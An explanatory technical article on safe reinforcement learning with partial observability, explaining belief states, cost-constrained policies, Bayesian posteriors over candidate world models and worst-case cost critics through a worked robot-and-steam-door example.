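# Worst-case critics over a Bayesian set of world models for safe reinforcement learning under partial observability

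## Hidden states, safety constraints and uncertainty about the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or machine that chooses actions) learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. Both become harder when the agent's sensors show only part of its surroundings, and harder still when nobody knows exactly how those surroundings respond to its actions. One family of methods handles uncertainty about these responses by keeping a short list of possible descriptions of the environment, all compatible with the data so far, and accepting a way of acting only if its predicted harm is tolerable under every description.

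### Acting on a history

The usual formal model of a decision problem with hidden parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of actions, observations and states that the agent never sees directly. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state after an action, an observation function O gives the probability of each observation in the resulting state, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

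*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the idea with an agent facing two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. In a robot version of this problem, a burst steam pipe replaces the tiger. The robot cannot see through the doors, but it can listen with a microphone, which picks up a hiss from the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the door with the steam behind it.

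All the robot has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Histories have an awkward property, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, put at the centre of the subject: they keep growing. The classical remedy is to compress the history into a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything that has happened. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

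$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each next state after the action, the factor O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. If T and O are correct, nothing else in the history would improve the estimate of the current state.

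The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the steam is on the left. One hiss from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. If the second hiss came from the right instead, the probability would return to 0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best long-run policy for these numbers is to keep listening until one side leads by two hisses. With a microphone that is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five.

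### A limit on harm

In the tiger problem injury is just a large negative reward, which fixes an exchange rate between harm and gain. If the prize behind the safe door rises from 10 to 1,000, a robot with a single move left does best to open a door blind: the gamble is worth 450 on average and listening is worth −1. Designers who do not want a bigger prize to buy more risk keep two signals apart, reward and cost, where cost measures harm alone. They then set a cost limit d, the highest expected total cost that a policy may have. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, write the resulting problem as

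$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

where π ranges over policies that act on histories, and V_r and V_c are the expected sums of reward and cost. (They discount later steps, so that an endless sum stays finite.) For the robot, let a run end when it opens a door, and let opening the steam door have a cost of 1 and a reward of zero. The expected cost is then simply the probability of a scalding, and d = 0.05 allows one in twenty runs to end that way. The limit binds an expectation. It does not promise anything about a particular run.

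A standard way to solve the problem turns the constraint into a price. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and the objective becomes

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy as if the reward were r − λc and changing λ by an amount proportional to V_c(π) − d. While the policy violates the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

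In the robot example, the best policy when λ is zero is to listen once and open the other door, for an average reward of 7.5 and a cost of 0.15. That cost is three times the limit, so λ rises. At about 4.1, the lead-of-two rule becomes the better policy, with an average reward of about 7.0 and a cost of 0.03. Because this cost is under the limit, λ falls until listening once is the best policy again. λ ends up hovering near 4.1 while the policy alternates between breaking the limit and being more cautious than the limit requires. This is why the theorem of Zaccaria and colleagues bounds the constraint violation on average over the iterations. They state that it does not make each policy along the way feasible, so a Lagrange multiplier offers little protection during the search for a safe policy.

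The policy step needs estimates of how much reward a policy will collect and how much harm it will do. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes actor-critic methods, in which an algorithm learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of that policy's future return from a given history or state (the critic). A constrained problem needs two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The cost critic is harder to train because the most direct way to learn how often a policy leads into steam is to let it happen. An alternative is to run the policy in simulation inside a world model, which is a complete hypothesis about how states, observations, rewards and costs arise from actions. The critic's estimate of harm is then only as accurate as that hypothesis.

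### Which state, and which model

Suppose the robot's microphone may be muffled, which would lower its probability of picking the correct side from 0.85 to 0.65. The robot now does not know which door hides the steam or how accurate its microphone is. A belief state represents only the first uncertainty. As *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains, a POMDP captures uncertainty about the state within one model, but not uncertainty about the model itself.

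The two gaps interact because every belief state depends on a model. Two hisses from the left mean a 97% chance of steam on the left if the microphone is clear, but a 78% chance if it is muffled. Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that the agent in their framework seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answered that a belief state computed from a correct model matches the true odds, so the reward it predicts is the true expected reward. This no longer holds if the model is wrong. A robot that assumes its microphone is clear when it is muffled can be 97% sure that the steam is on the left and be wrong about 22% of the time.

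One response is to replace belief states with another running summary of the history, such as a window of the most recent observations and actions, which an agent can maintain without a model. Sinha and Mahajan survey policies that act on such summaries. However, this approach gives a robot no information about how reliable its microphone is.

Uncertainty about which model is right is epistemic, which means that it comes from lack of knowledge and that data can reduce it. Microphone noise remains even when the robot knows the microphone's accuracy exactly. If that accuracy is 0.85, the robot will still hear the wrong side 15% of the time.

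For a finite list of models m₁, …, mₙ with prior probabilities w₁, …, wₙ, Bayes' rule says how data should shift the weights. After a history h,

$$P(m_i \mid h) = \frac{w_i\, P(h \mid m_i)}{\sum_j w_j\, P(h \mid m_j)}$$

Here P(h | m_i) is the probability of the observations in h under model m_i, given the agent's actions. The result is the model posterior. It takes little extra computation once the belief state is being updated, because the denominator of the belief update above is the probability of the latest observation under the model in use, and the product of those denominators over all steps is P(h | m_i).

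Suppose the clear microphone has a prior of 95% and the muffled one 5%. The first hiss from the left doesn't change these weights, because its probability is one half under both models. A second hiss from the same side has probability 0.745 under the clear model and 0.545 under the muffled one, which raises the clear model's weight only to 96.3%. The robot is by now ready to open a door, so a policy can act long before there is enough data to tell which model is right.

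The list of models and its posterior form one larger POMDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, i), where s is an ordinary state and i is the index of a model. The index is hidden, stays fixed during a run, and determines which transition, observation and reward functions apply. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that this construction is sound for any finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. The probability of (s, i) is the posterior weight of model i times the probability of s in that model's own belief state. In the robot example, the two unknowns become a single hidden state with four possible values instead of two.

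Conservation biologists have used a simpler version for years. In *MOMDPs*, Chades, Carwardine and colleagues (2021) plan the management of the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. They treat the population size as visible and the right model of its dynamics as the hidden variable.

### Averages and worst cases

Since the larger POMDP is just another POMDP, an agent could put a prior on the index and apply the methods above to keep the average cost under d. This approach is hard to fault if only reward matters and the prior is trustworthy, but it gives a weak guarantee of safety.

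The lead-of-two rule sends the robot into the steam in 3.0% of runs if the microphone is clear and in 22.5% if it is muffled. With a weight of 95% on the clear microphone and 5% on the muffled one, the average is 4.0%, so the rule passes a limit of 5%. But if the microphone is muffled, the rate is more than four times the limit. Brice and colleagues justify a robust formulation on the grounds that good average performance under an arbitrary prior can conceal poor behaviour in one of the candidate models.

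Costs are never negative, so if the weighted average is at most d, the cost under model i is at most d/wᵢ, and the average constraint gives no better bound than that. With d = 0.05 and a weight of 5%, the bound is 1, which gives no protection. A policy that is harmless under every other model can therefore satisfy the constraint even if it is certain to cause injury under a model whose prior weight is at most d. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that a technician swapped the microphone's left and right channels. Under that model the lead-of-two rule ends in the steam in 97% of runs, and the average, with a clear microphone in the other 99 cases, is again about 4%. Listening longer would not reveal the fault either. The steam is equally likely to be on either side, so every sequence of hisses has the same probability whether or not the channels are swapped, and the posterior probability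 of a swap stays at 1% until the robot opens a door.

A worst-case constraint drops the weights and asks for the limit to hold under each model separately:

$$\max_i\, V_c^{(i)}(\pi) \le d$$

A policy that satisfies the worst-case constraint also satisfies the averaged constraint for every prior, but a policy can satisfy the averaged constraint for one prior and still violate the worst-case one, as the robot shows. In the larger POMDP, averaging fixes a probability distribution over the hidden index in advance. Bovy and colleagues, who take the worst case over reward, instead let an adversary pick the least favourable distribution. Their motivating example is a group of experts who disagree about an endangered bird and whom nobody wants to rank.

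When the list contains a clear and a muffled microphone, the robot can meet the worst-case constraint with a moderate amount of extra listening. It waits until one side leads by five, which lowers the risk to 4.3% even if the microphone is muffled. If the microphone is clear, this takes about seven rounds of listening on average, when fewer than three would have been enough.

When the list includes the model with swapped channels, the safety limit restricts the robot far more. Under any rule, the robot's risks under the two wirings add up to the probability that it opens a door, so a 5% limit under both means it can open one in at most one run in ten. A worst-case constraint ignores how improbable each model is, so one far-fetched model can rule out nearly everything useful. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues made a similar criticism of the non-Bayesian treatments of modelling error that they knew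 in 2015, which they judged either very conservative or computationally infeasible.

The two approaches can be combined by using the posterior, or a sample from it, to select a set of plausible models, and then taking the worst case over that set only. The worst-case critic is the highest cost predicted by any model in the set. Whether to include the swapped channels in this set becomes an explicit choice, and the robot's safety may depend on it.

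Bayes' rule can only move weight among the models on the list. The assumption that the true environment is one of them is called realizability. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), which uses a hidden model index to identify an unknown object, defines its problem so that the true model belongs to a known finite set and never changes. Realizability is a substantial assumption when the designer wrote the list by hand or learned it from limited data. If the microphone is dead and its hisses are pure noise, the posterior still divides all its weight between "clear" and "muffled", and the robot that waits for a lead of five opens the wrong door half the time.

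## How a worst-case critic works, with a worked example

An agent with a worst-case critic alternates between planning and acting. Before each episode (one run from start to finish) it selects the models that still fit its data, computes the cost of its policy in each one, and adjusts the policy until the highest of these costs is within the limit. It then runs the policy in the real environment and updates the model posterior with what it observed. In outline:

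```
given: models m_1 ... m_n with weights w_1 ... w_n, cost limit d,
       share β, step sizes α and η, policy π, multiplier λ ≥ 0

for each episode:
    S ← the top-weighted models that together hold more than β of the weight
    repeat:
        for each model m_i in S:
            C_i ← expected total cost of π in m_i
        j ← the model in S with the highest cost
        if C_j ≤ d and π has the highest reward so far: store π
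        π ← π + α × gradient of [ V_r(π) − λ C_j(π) ]
        λ ← max(0, λ + η (C_j − d))
    run the stored policy and record the history h
    for each model m_i:
        w_i ← w_i × P(h | m_i)
    rescale the weights so that they add up to one
```

The worst-case critic is the line that picks j. If S contains only one model, the outline reduces to the Lagrange-multiplier method for one known POMDP, with the added precaution of storing the best policy that meets the limit.

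### Three microphones

In this constructed example, the robot from the tiger problem has a microphone that is clear, dusty or muffled. It picks up the hiss from the correct side with probability q = 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, respectively. Given the data so far, these three models have posterior weights of 85%, 10% and 5%. The cost of a policy is again its probability of a scalding, with a limit of 5%. To keep the arithmetic short, we limit the robot to one kind of rule: listen until one side leads by k hisses, then open the other door.

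The risk of such a rule has a simple formula. A hiss from the left and a hiss from the right cancel out as evidence, so when the robot stops, only the lead matters. The odds that the leading side is the correct one are (q/(1−q))^k, however long the robot listened, and the probability of a scalding is

$$C_q(k) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^k}$$

Each listen moves the lead towards the correct side by 2q − 1 on average, so the expected number of listens is k(1 − 2C_q(k))/(2q − 1). The rewards are the same as before.

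| Lead k | Risk if clear | Risk if dusty | Risk if muffled | Weighted average risk | Listens if clear | Reward if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 4.7% | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 7.1 | 2.9 |

To meet the limit, the agent needs a lead of two with a clear microphone, three with a dusty one and five with a muffled one. An agent that averages over the posterior would choose a lead of two, where that average is 4.7%.

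### Choosing the plausible set

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) motivates using the maximum harm estimate with the example of a committee. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one unknown member's theory is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, whereas the committee's highest harm estimate is never below the correct member's. This reasoning holds only if the correct member is on the committee, so how the agent chooses the members matters a lot.

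The simplest rule keeps every model whose posterior weight is above a fixed threshold. A threshold of 1% would keep all three microphones. But this rule works badly on long lists. If a thousand models share the weight equally, each has 0.1%, and the rule keeps none. Comparing each weight with the largest weight instead avoids an empty set.

The outline above follows a different rule, which comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent adds models to a set in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a share β. It has no separate cost signal. It chooses the policy that maximises the lowest expected reward across the set, and it recomputes both at every time step. A higher β adds more models and makes the agent more cautious, and Cohen and Hutter prove their safety result for a sufficiently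 high β.

In the microphone example, the result can be very sensitive to β. With β = 0.9, the set contains only the clear and dusty models. A lead of three then passes, even though the true risk is 13.5% if the microphone is muffled. With β = 0.95, the set barely includes the muffled model, because the other two hold exactly 95% of the weight and the rule requires more than that. Suppose the robot then tests its microphone once, on a pair of doors where it knows which side has the steam. If the hiss comes from the correct side, the weight of the muffled model falls from 5% to 3.9%, and the model drops out of the set. A muffled microphone passes this test 65% of the time, so a robot with one would probably discard the true model after a single sound. With β = 0.99, the robot would keep the muffled model for about 17 test hisses, assuming that the microphone is clear and errs at its usual rate.

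When the world models are neural networks or continuous functions, there is no list to rank. Agents then draw n models at random from the posterior. Each draw picks a model of weight w with probability w, so n draws miss it with probability (1 − w)^n. Five draws, the number that As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, report for one of their comparisons, would miss the muffled microphone 77% of the time. Thirty draws would still miss it 21% of the time. Keeping the chance of a miss below δ takes

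$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - w)}$$

draws, which is 59 if w and δ are both 5%. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of the same form for continuous dynamics, where the place of w is taken by the probability that a randomly drawn function is close to the true one everywhere. They describe the bound as conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

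Each of these rules either includes a model or excludes it. Bengio and colleagues soften this cutoff by choosing the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, then using that theory's harm estimate. For a lead of two, the products are 2.6% for the clear microphone, 1.0% for the dusty one and 1.1% for the muffled one. The clear model has the largest product, so the rule uses its harm estimate of 3.0% and allows the action. Their theorem guarantees that the estimate is an upper bound on the true harm once there is enough data, but at these weights the robot doesn't have enough.

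### Computing the cost in each model

For each model in the set, the agent needs the expected cost of its policy from any history h onwards. Write C_i(h) for this value in model i. It is zero at the end of the episode, and before that it satisfies

$$C_i(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Bigl[\,c_i(h,a) + \sum_o P_i(o \mid h, a)\, C_i(hao)\Bigr]$$

Here c_i(h, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a after history h, under model i's belief over the hidden state. P_i(o | h, a) is the probability of the next observation o in that model, and hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o. The C_i in the outline is the value at the start of the episode.

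The beliefs differ between models, but the policy must be the same function of the history in all of them. If the policy received model i's belief whenever the agent simulated model i, it would have a hint about which model is true that it would not get in the real environment. The critics can safely use such information because the agent needs them only during planning.

Since histories keep growing, working implementations replace them with something of fixed size. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses finite-state controllers, which are policies with a fixed number of memory nodes and a rule for moving between them after each observation. The robot's running tally of hisses is a controller of this kind. The hidden state and the memory node together form an ordinary Markov chain, so the agent can find the expected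 total in each model by solving a set of linear equations, without beliefs or simulated runs. Controllers suit problems with a modest number of states.

LAMBDA (Lagrangian Model-Based Agent), a system by Yarden As and colleagues, works with camera images instead. It uses a recurrent neural network to compress past images and actions into a vector. Each sampled world model then generates imaginary sequences of such vectors, with predicted rewards and costs, and LAMBDA estimates the policy's cost from these sequences.

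Either way, the computation grows in proportion to the number of models. A forum post that shares the title *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* sketches an alternative for very large model classes, in which an adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple model that fits the past data and makes the plan look bad. This saves computation, but if the adversary misses the worst model, the agent underestimates the cost.

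The agent could also replace the maximum with an average here and change nothing else. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a history-dependent agent on a posterior over world models this way in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, and question whether learning from a fixed dataset always requires pessimism. Their focus is reward, but under a cost limit, an agent using the average would accept the lead-of-two rule.

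### Updating the policy and the multiplier

If one model is strictly the worst, it remains the worst after a small enough change to the policy. The gradient of the maximum is then the gradient of that model's cost, so the agent can ignore the other models for one step.

When two models are nearly tied for worst, successive updates can undo each other. Suppose the set contains both the ordinary and the swapped wiring of the microphone. If swapped wiring is the worst model, the update makes the robot less inclined to trust the hisses. This raises the risk under ordinary wiring, which becomes the worst model, and the next update reverses the first. Galesloot and colleagues, who maximise worst-case reward without a cost limit, point out that a step along the current worst model's gradient need not improve the worst case. Their algorithm therefore returns the best policy it found at any iteration,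 and the outline stores policies for the same reason.

Another option is to use all the models whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. The highest cost is within the limit exactly when every cost is, so the agent can give each model its own multiplier or penalty. In some of their experiments, Vignola and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each sampled model whose predicted cost is too high. Each update then accounts for several dangerous models but requires more gradients. A third option is a logarithmic barrier, which penalises a policy more and more steeply as it nears the limit.

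Designers also have to decide which model supplies the reward. As and colleagues take the highest reward estimate among the sampled models to encourage the agent to explore, while Vignola and colleagues use the mean of their learned dynamics. In the robot example, the reward comes from the clear-microphone model, which has most of the weight.

With all three microphones in the set, the muffled one is the worst for every lead from one to five. The multiplier λ starts at zero, where the best rule is to listen once. That rule has a worst-case risk of 35%, which is above the limit, so λ rises. The best rule becomes a lead of two when λ reaches about 4, three at about 15, four at about 25 and five at about 42. Of these, only a lead of five meets the limit. A multiplier of about 4.1 was enough when the clear microphone was the only model, so protecting the robot against a model with 5% of the weight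 requires a multiplier about ten times as large. λ then stays around 42, and the policy alternates between a lead of four, with a worst-case risk of 7.8%, and a lead of five, with a worst-case risk of 4.3%. The robot uses the lead of five because the best policy that met the limit is stored.

If the microphone is clear, the extra listening lowers the robot's reward from 7.0 to 2.9. The robot loses this 4.1 by satisfying the constraint under every plausible model instead of under the true one alone. The loss of reward shrinks as data come in. Once the set no longer includes the muffled model, a lead of three is enough, the average number of listens falls from 7.1 to 4.2, and the loss falls to 1.3.

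Randomising would recover a little more reward. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the optimal policy of a constrained POMDP may have to be random, which is never necessary in a POMDP without constraints. If the robot uses a lead of four in about a fifth of its runs and a lead of five in the rest, its worst-case risk is exactly 5% and its reward rises from 2.9 to 3.1.

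This loss of reward adds to the losses from having a limit and from not seeing the state. Zaccaria and colleagues computed both of those losses for a grid-navigation task with a single known model. An agent that sees its position and keeps to the limit can get a reward of 4.162. Hiding the position behind noisy observations reduces this to about 3.43. Lifting the limit while the position is still hidden raises the reward to about 3.90, but the expected cost nearly doubles, from 0.68 to 1.30.

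Sometimes no useful policy passes, as when the robot's list includes the swapped wiring. Vignola and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one policy is safe, with a margin, under every model the agent considers at the start. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets a mentor, who may be human, choose the action whenever the agent's own worst-case value is zero. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent checks at every step that the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost of switching to a fallback policy it had from the outset, is below the limit. If it isn't, the agent switches to the fallback.

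### One worst model per episode, or one per step

The outline keeps each model fixed for a whole episode and takes the maximum at the end. A common alternative moves the maximum inside the recursion:

$$U(h) = \max_{i \in S} \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Bigl[\,c_i(h,a) + \sum_o P_i(o \mid h, a)\, U(hao)\Bigr]$$

The worst model can now change at every step, so the resulting cost, U(h), is never lower than the cost under the worst fixed model. If C_i(h) is the cost under model i, then C_i(h) ≤ U(h) for every history h and every model i in the set.

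The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. (To keep all the values well defined, assume that every model gives every observation some probability.) At the end both sides are zero. Now suppose that the inequality holds for all histories one step longer than h. Then for any model i,

$$C_i(h) \le \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Bigl[\,c_i(h,a) + \sum_o P_i(o \mid h, a)\, U(hao)\Bigr] \le U(h)$$

The first step holds because U(hao) is at least as large as each C_i(hao) it replaces, and the probabilities multiplying these terms are nonnegative. The second step holds because U(h) is the maximum of the middle expression over all models, including i. Since i was arbitrary, the inequality also holds for the worst fixed model. If episodes never end and later costs are discounted and bounded, the same argument applies to the first T steps, and T can then grow without limit.

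The per-step equation can give a much higher cost than the worst fixed model. Suppose a robot patrols ten corridors, one of which has a leaking pipe. Each of ten models places the leak in a different corridor, and the damage shows only when a technician inspects the robot afterwards. Passing the leak adds a cost of 1, so the patrol has a total cost of 1 under every fixed model. The per-step equation uses the worst model for each corridor, so it counts a leak in all ten and gives a total of 10. A cost limit of 2 would allow the patrol under the fixed-model calculation and forbid it under the per-step one, although no model contains more than one leak.

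Galesloot and colleagues consider earlier robust POMDP methods potentially too conservative, because they typically treat the uncertainty at each state and action as independent, which lets the whole environment change at each step. Their own adversary picks one POMDP at the start and must keep it. But the per-step version needs only one value per history instead of one for each model, and it also covers an environment that changes during an episode, such as a microphone that gathers dust while the robot listens. For the lead-of-k rules the two calculations agree, because the muffled microphone is the worst model at every history, so the adversary gains nothing by switching.

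Switching models at random has the opposite effect. If a simulator redraws the microphone before every listen, with weights of 85%, 10% and 5%, the hisses behave like those of a single microphone with q = 0.83. The lead-of-two rule then has a simulated risk of 4.0%, which is below the 4.7% average and far below the muffled model's 22.5%, because a run with one good and one bad draw looks much like any other run. Taking the maximum over several such simulations would hardly help.

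Vignola and colleagues compared simulations that randomly redraw the dynamics at each time step with simulations that keep one sampled function for the whole run. Their safety theorem doesn't cover redrawing at each step. The choice made little difference on two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Neither redrawing at each step nor drawing functions once at the start of training ever broke the limit. The only violations, of about 0.03 against a limit of 1.5, came from a variant that drew new whole functions before each episode. Perhaps the sampled functions disagreed too little on these tasks for the distinction to matter.

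*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, for an agent that sees the state but is unsure of the dynamics. The paper shows that this is equivalent to facing an adversary who can act at every step within a limited budget. The adversary can make bad models, and bad luck within a model, more probable, but cannot multiply the probability of any complete history by more than 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. Applied to the robot's cost at that α, the measure raises the risk of the lead-of-two rule from an average of 4.7% to 94%, and that of the lead-of-five rule from 0.27% to 5.4%. It is stricter here than the worst fixed model because it counts ordinary bad luck as well as uncertainty about the model.

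A fourth approach uses no list of models. Wendl and colleagues add a penalty to the predicted cost and prove that the penalised value is an upper bound on the cost under the worst plausible dynamics, so one critic is enough. Vignola and colleagues object that methods that tighten the constraint this way tend to be too conservative, and offer their set of sampled models as a remedy.

### Several models or several critics

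Each C_i in the outline belongs to a different world model. An alternative is to train several cost critics on the same data and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its agent's caution according to the critic's uncertainty, aiming to avoid overly conservative policies. The two designs look alike in code because both may end by taking a maximum over several networks, but they account for different kinds of uncertainty.

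More simulated runs can remove disagreement between critics trained on the same data, but settling a disagreement between models takes real observations. Suppose ten networks learn the risk of the lead-of-two rule from simulated runs with a clear microphone. Their estimates differ at first because they start from different random settings, but all ten approach 3.0% as the number of runs grows, even if the real microphone is muffled and the real risk is 22.5%. Mixing the three microphones in the training runs, in proportion to their weights, would make all ten converge on 4.7% instead. If each microphone has its own critic, the three estimates approach 3.0%, 10.0% and 22.5%, and further simulation only makes the differences clearer.

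Critics trained on the same data still help detect errors in the networks themselves, for instance in situations that few runs reached. A critic for a single world model can make such errors too, so an agent could use a small group of critics for each model.

LAMBDA falls between the two designs. It simulates a limited number of steps in each sampled model and estimates the remaining cost with one shared cost critic. The simulated steps can therefore differ between models, but the critic assigns the same remaining cost to a given end point whichever model reached it. LAMBDA trains this critic on the highest of the models' estimates, so the critic's value at the end of a simulation already includes a maximum, possibly from a different model than the one being simulated. This resembles the per-step equation, except that the worst model can change every few steps instead of at every step. The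 patrol example suggests that this could overstate the cost in long episodes. Separate critics would avoid the problem, but the agent would have to train and store one for every model it samples.

### The parts in published systems

The complete design would combine a posterior over a finite list of POMDPs, a separate cost critic for each model and a policy update under a cost limit. Each part appears in an existing system, but no system has all three. LAMBDA and CERL come closest among the systems in the table. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning).

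| System | Worst case over | Posterior | Cost limit | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Lowest reward among the top models | Exact, but intractable in general | No | Yes |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Lowest reward among all listed POMDPs | No | No | Yes |
| Rigter and colleagues | Budgeted changes to prior and dynamics | Yes | No | No |
| As and colleagues (LAMBDA) | Highest cost among sampled models | Approximate | Yes | Yes |
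| As and colleagues (CERL) | Highest cost among ensemble members | Approximate | Yes | Yes |
| Vignola and colleagues | Cost in every sampled model | Samples trimmed to fit the data | Yes | Not in the theory |

LAMBDA and CERL both learn from images, hold several world models and constrain the highest predicted cost. Their models are neural networks with different parameters, and the spread of those parameters stands in for the posterior. Neither method starts from a list of candidate POMDPs whose weights Bayes' rule can update exactly. This makes it hard to say how much weight a dangerous possibility would need before one of the networks represented it, whereas in the example of the robot with three microphones, we can calculate that weight with a line of arithmetic.

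CERL is closer to a worst-case critic, because it evaluates the policy separately in each ensemble member and uses the most pessimistic result. It is unclear from its description whether each member also has its own trained critic network. The experiments on these two systems therefore test a worst-case cost estimate over approximate models, while the exact results for listed POMDPs come from systems with no cost limit.

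## Keeping the true model in the set: the pessimistic agent and the harm bound

If β is badly chosen, the robot in the microphone example could discard the true model after one sound and lose the critic's protection. Cohen and Hutter, and Bengio and colleagues, work out how to choose the plausible set so that this almost never happens.

In both papers, a world model can be any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the whole history. Summing over a POMDP's hidden states gives such a rule, so the results cover partial observability. Both papers use the exact model posterior and assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true model positive weight. Neither paper bounds expected total cost, although Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm from each action.

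### How far the true model's weight can fall

Data tend to raise the true model's weight, but an unlucky run of observations can lower it. To find out how far the weight can fall, Bengio and colleagues track its inverse.

Let w be the present posterior weight of the true model. The next observation o has probability p(o) under the true model and p̄(o) under the posterior-weighted average of all the models. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(o)/p̄(o) to give the new weight w′. Since real observations occur with probabilities p(o), the expected inverse of the new weight is

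$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w'}\right] = \sum_o p(o)\,\frac{\bar p(o)}{w\,p(o)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_o \bar p(o) \le \frac{1}{w}$$

The sums run over the observations that the true model allows. Other models may give some probability to observations that the true model rules out, so the last step is an inequality. The muffled microphone starts with a weight of 5%, so the inverse of its weight starts at 20. After one test sound, the inverse is 25.5 with probability 0.65 or 9.7 with probability 0.35, which again averages 20.

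A positive quantity that never grows on average rarely becomes much larger than it was at the start. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a price never rises on average, no plan for selling the share can make an expected profit. Now suppose the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Buying the share and selling it at that moment would return more than the purchase price on average, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any δ in place of 5%, and the general result is Ville's inequality. If w\* is the prior weight of the true model m\*, then

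$$\Pr\Bigl[\,P(m^* \mid h_t) \ge \delta\, w^* \ \text{ for all } t\,\Bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

With a prior of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this floor is 0.01. The models' weights add up to one, so at most 100 models can have weights at or above the floor. An agent that always keeps every such model has at least a 95% chance of never dropping the true model.

The floor holds simultaneously at all times, so δ doesn't accumulate as the agent runs longer. The floor doesn't depend on how many wrong models are on the list. It also doesn't depend on the agent's policy, because Bayes' rule uses only the probabilities of observations given the actions.

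Raising the floor much higher requires further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show this with two models that disagree only about the first observation. One result has probability δ under the true model and is certain under the other. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.2 on the true model, that result occurs in one run out of twenty and cuts the true model's weight from 20% to 1.2%. Later observations don't change the weight, because both models predict fair coin tosses from then on.

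If the observations were independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two models were identical, the true model's weight would tend to one. But an agent's choices affect what it observes, so two models that differ only about an action nobody takes will keep the same relative weights, however long the agent runs.

### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent maximises the lowest expected reward across the models that together hold a share β of the posterior. Some model in this set will usually predict a poor result for an untried action, so the agent rarely has a reason to try anything new, and a mentor does the exploring instead.

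At each step the agent draws one world model from the model posterior and one policy from a posterior over the policies the mentor might be following. It then computes how much reward that policy would earn in that model. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. If rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, an apparent advantage of 0.2 leads the agent to ask the mentor one time in ten. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

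The performance theorem assumes that the mentor's policy, like the true world model, is on the agent's list with a positive prior weight. It also assumes that every reward the agent really receives is above some fixed positive number, although the models may still predict zero. This makes the worst-case value zero only finitely often. Then, with probability one,

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\,\bigl[V(\pi_\beta \mid h_t) - V(\pi_m \mid h_t)\bigr] \ge 0$$

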